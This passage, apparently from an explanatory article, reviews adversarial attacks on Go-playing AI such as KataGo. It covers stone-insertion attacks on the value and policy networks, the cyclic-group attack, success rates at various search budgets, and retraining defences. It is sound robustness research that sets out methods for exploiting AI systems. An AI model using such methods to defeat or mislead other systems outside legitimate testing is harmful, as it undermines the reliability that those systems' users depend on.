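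An attack on the value counted as successful if the program's estimate of its winning chance was then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. An attack on the policy had to make the program prefer a move that lowered its winning chance by at least that much. With more than one simulation, both criteria apply to the output of the search. The table gives the share of games in which the attack succeeded.

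| Simulations | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, one stone | 100% | 89% | 89% | 84% | 53% |
| Value, up to two stones | 100% | 95% | 95% | 89% | 58% |
| Policy, one stone | 84% | 100% | 95% | 79% | 21% |
| Policy, up to two stones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves at 50 simulations, but in the full results that figure belongs to the value.)

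These figures count an attack as successful if it finds a single misleading position among the roughly 600,000 candidates in a game, so the number of positions tested per success better indicates how rare the errors are. The paper's averages imply that the attack on the value tested about 1,000 positions per success at one simulation and about 130,000 at 50. The attack on the policy tested about 18,000 at one simulation, 3,300 at five and 130,000 at 50. The tests ran backwards from the end of each game, so the positions are not a random sample, but the results suggest that 50 simulations remove the great majority of these errors.

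The policy was easier to mislead at five simulations than at one. With so few visits, one wrong evaluation can outweigh a good prior, so value errors probably add to the policy's errors. At 50 simulations, the prior may be the main obstacle. In one of the paper's examples, the added stones gave the right move such a small prior that the search had still not found how good it was.

These errors probably fade because they depend heavily on the most recent moves. The added stones enter the network's input as the last moves played, and Lan and colleagues found that KataGo often recovers if a different move appears last. They edited the network's output by averaging the policy from the true move order with the policy from a rearranged one. Without search, this reduced the one-stone attack's success rate against the policy from 84% to 58%. Deeper in the tree, the added stones are no longer the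 most recent moves, so the network should evaluate many positions below the root soundly, which would make the disturbance act more like a root-only edit. A cyclic group, by contrast, stays on the board in almost every position the search examines.

Amateur players could confirm that all of the sampled wrong moves chosen by the policy alone were mistakes, but they could confirm only 70% of those chosen by the search, which were subtler.

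### What a responding opponent adds

Lan and colleagues could not steer a program into their misleading positions during a game. Wang and colleagues object that the positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An opponent who plays a whole game has to create the misleading position with legal moves, but can adapt to each reply.

Cyclic groups are very rare in normal play, so ordinary games would hardly reveal the error, but steering makes them common. Steering also explains a difference between attackers. Without further training, the KataGo attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong Go program. Yet a Go expert on the team, who had learned the method from the attacker's games, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo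 bot on a public server, and beat that bot even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. In the comments on the forum post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an experienced player explains that Go programs misjudge the same final positions but choose different moves to reach them. The trained attacker had memorised sequences that suited KataGo, whereas a person can adjust the sequences to each program.

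An edited network's low error rate on ordinary test positions is weak evidence of how well it will play against an opponent who looks for the edit.

A responding opponent can also pose a problem again and again. If the program fails with probability p each time, and one failure loses the game, its chance of losing within n such moves is

1 - (1 - p)^n

Wang and colleagues built a board on which Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by connecting two of them whenever White plays between them. A single missed reply loses the game. People find this trivial, but KataGo, playing Black against a copy of itself, loses 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that KataGo struggles because it has to play for so long without a mistake. If the defence takes 20 correct replies, a failure rate of 2.5% per reply would explain the result, since 1 - 0.975²⁰ is 0.40. A test on a few dozen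 single positions could easily miss an error that small.

The formula assumes that the failures are independent. They aren't in the cyclic attack, where KataGo usually has many chances to save its group and must miss all of them to lose. In one game, the attacker began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have escaped until move 189. With an independent 5% chance of playing a saving move on each of those more than 50 turns, KataGo would have escaped about 95% of the time. Instead, the newer network repeats the same misjudgement turn after turn. An older KataGo network often escaped an early form of the attack by luck, because it played many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead.

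An edit can do harm in both ways. If it causes small errors that vary from position to position, they accumulate over the game as in the formula, and a search that lowers p lowers the total risk. If it distorts the evaluation of one lasting feature, the opponent only needs to create that feature once.

### Retrained networks

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. This training changes the network's weights, so it is an every-node edit, meant to repair the evaluation. It worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won only 6% of games against the policy alone and none of 50 when KataGo searched with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at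 100,000 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with later KataGo networks and a network of their own, which they put through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. Each row of the table shows an attacker trained against the network or kind of network named in that row. The last column, calculated from the win rates, gives the Elo the attacker loses each time KataGo's visits double.

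| Network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Elo lost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 37 |
| After nine rounds of defence | 59% | 42% | 30 |

Between 4,096 and ten million visits per move, the original attack loses about 41 Elo each time KataGo's visits double. The May 2024 and December networks faced different attackers, so the May network isn't necessarily weaker. If the rate in the May row continued, KataGo would need roughly 180 million visits per move to reduce the attacker's win rate to 10%.

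Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a program's robustness by comparing how fast its results improve with more search against an attacker and against a copy of itself on a fixed budget. All the defended networks improved more slowly against the strongest attackers than against their copies. Other attacks weakened quickly as search increased. One won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another won 91% against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones that the rule against repeated positions then kept KataGo from recapturing. This attack also weakened at larger budgets, probably because the search applies that rule exactly.

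Search also amplified the repairs made in the nine rounds. After each round, the new network usually beat the attacker it had trained against if it had at least 16 visits, but it remained vulnerable at the lowest budgets. The repairs also weakened ordinary play, and the original network won 66% of games against the final one when each used 4,096 visits.

The flaw does not come from the convolutional design that most Go programs share. Tseng and colleagues trained a network based on a vision transformer, and a cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They consider self-play training a likely cause, since a program that plays only itself may never learn to punish the mistake. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that mixing convolutional and transformer layers lowered the average success rate of the existing cyclic attack from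 70% to 24%, though a newly trained attacker might do better.

KataGo has since moved to transformers as well. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes the new networks as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack on them, and the newest official network with measured results against it is from May 2024.
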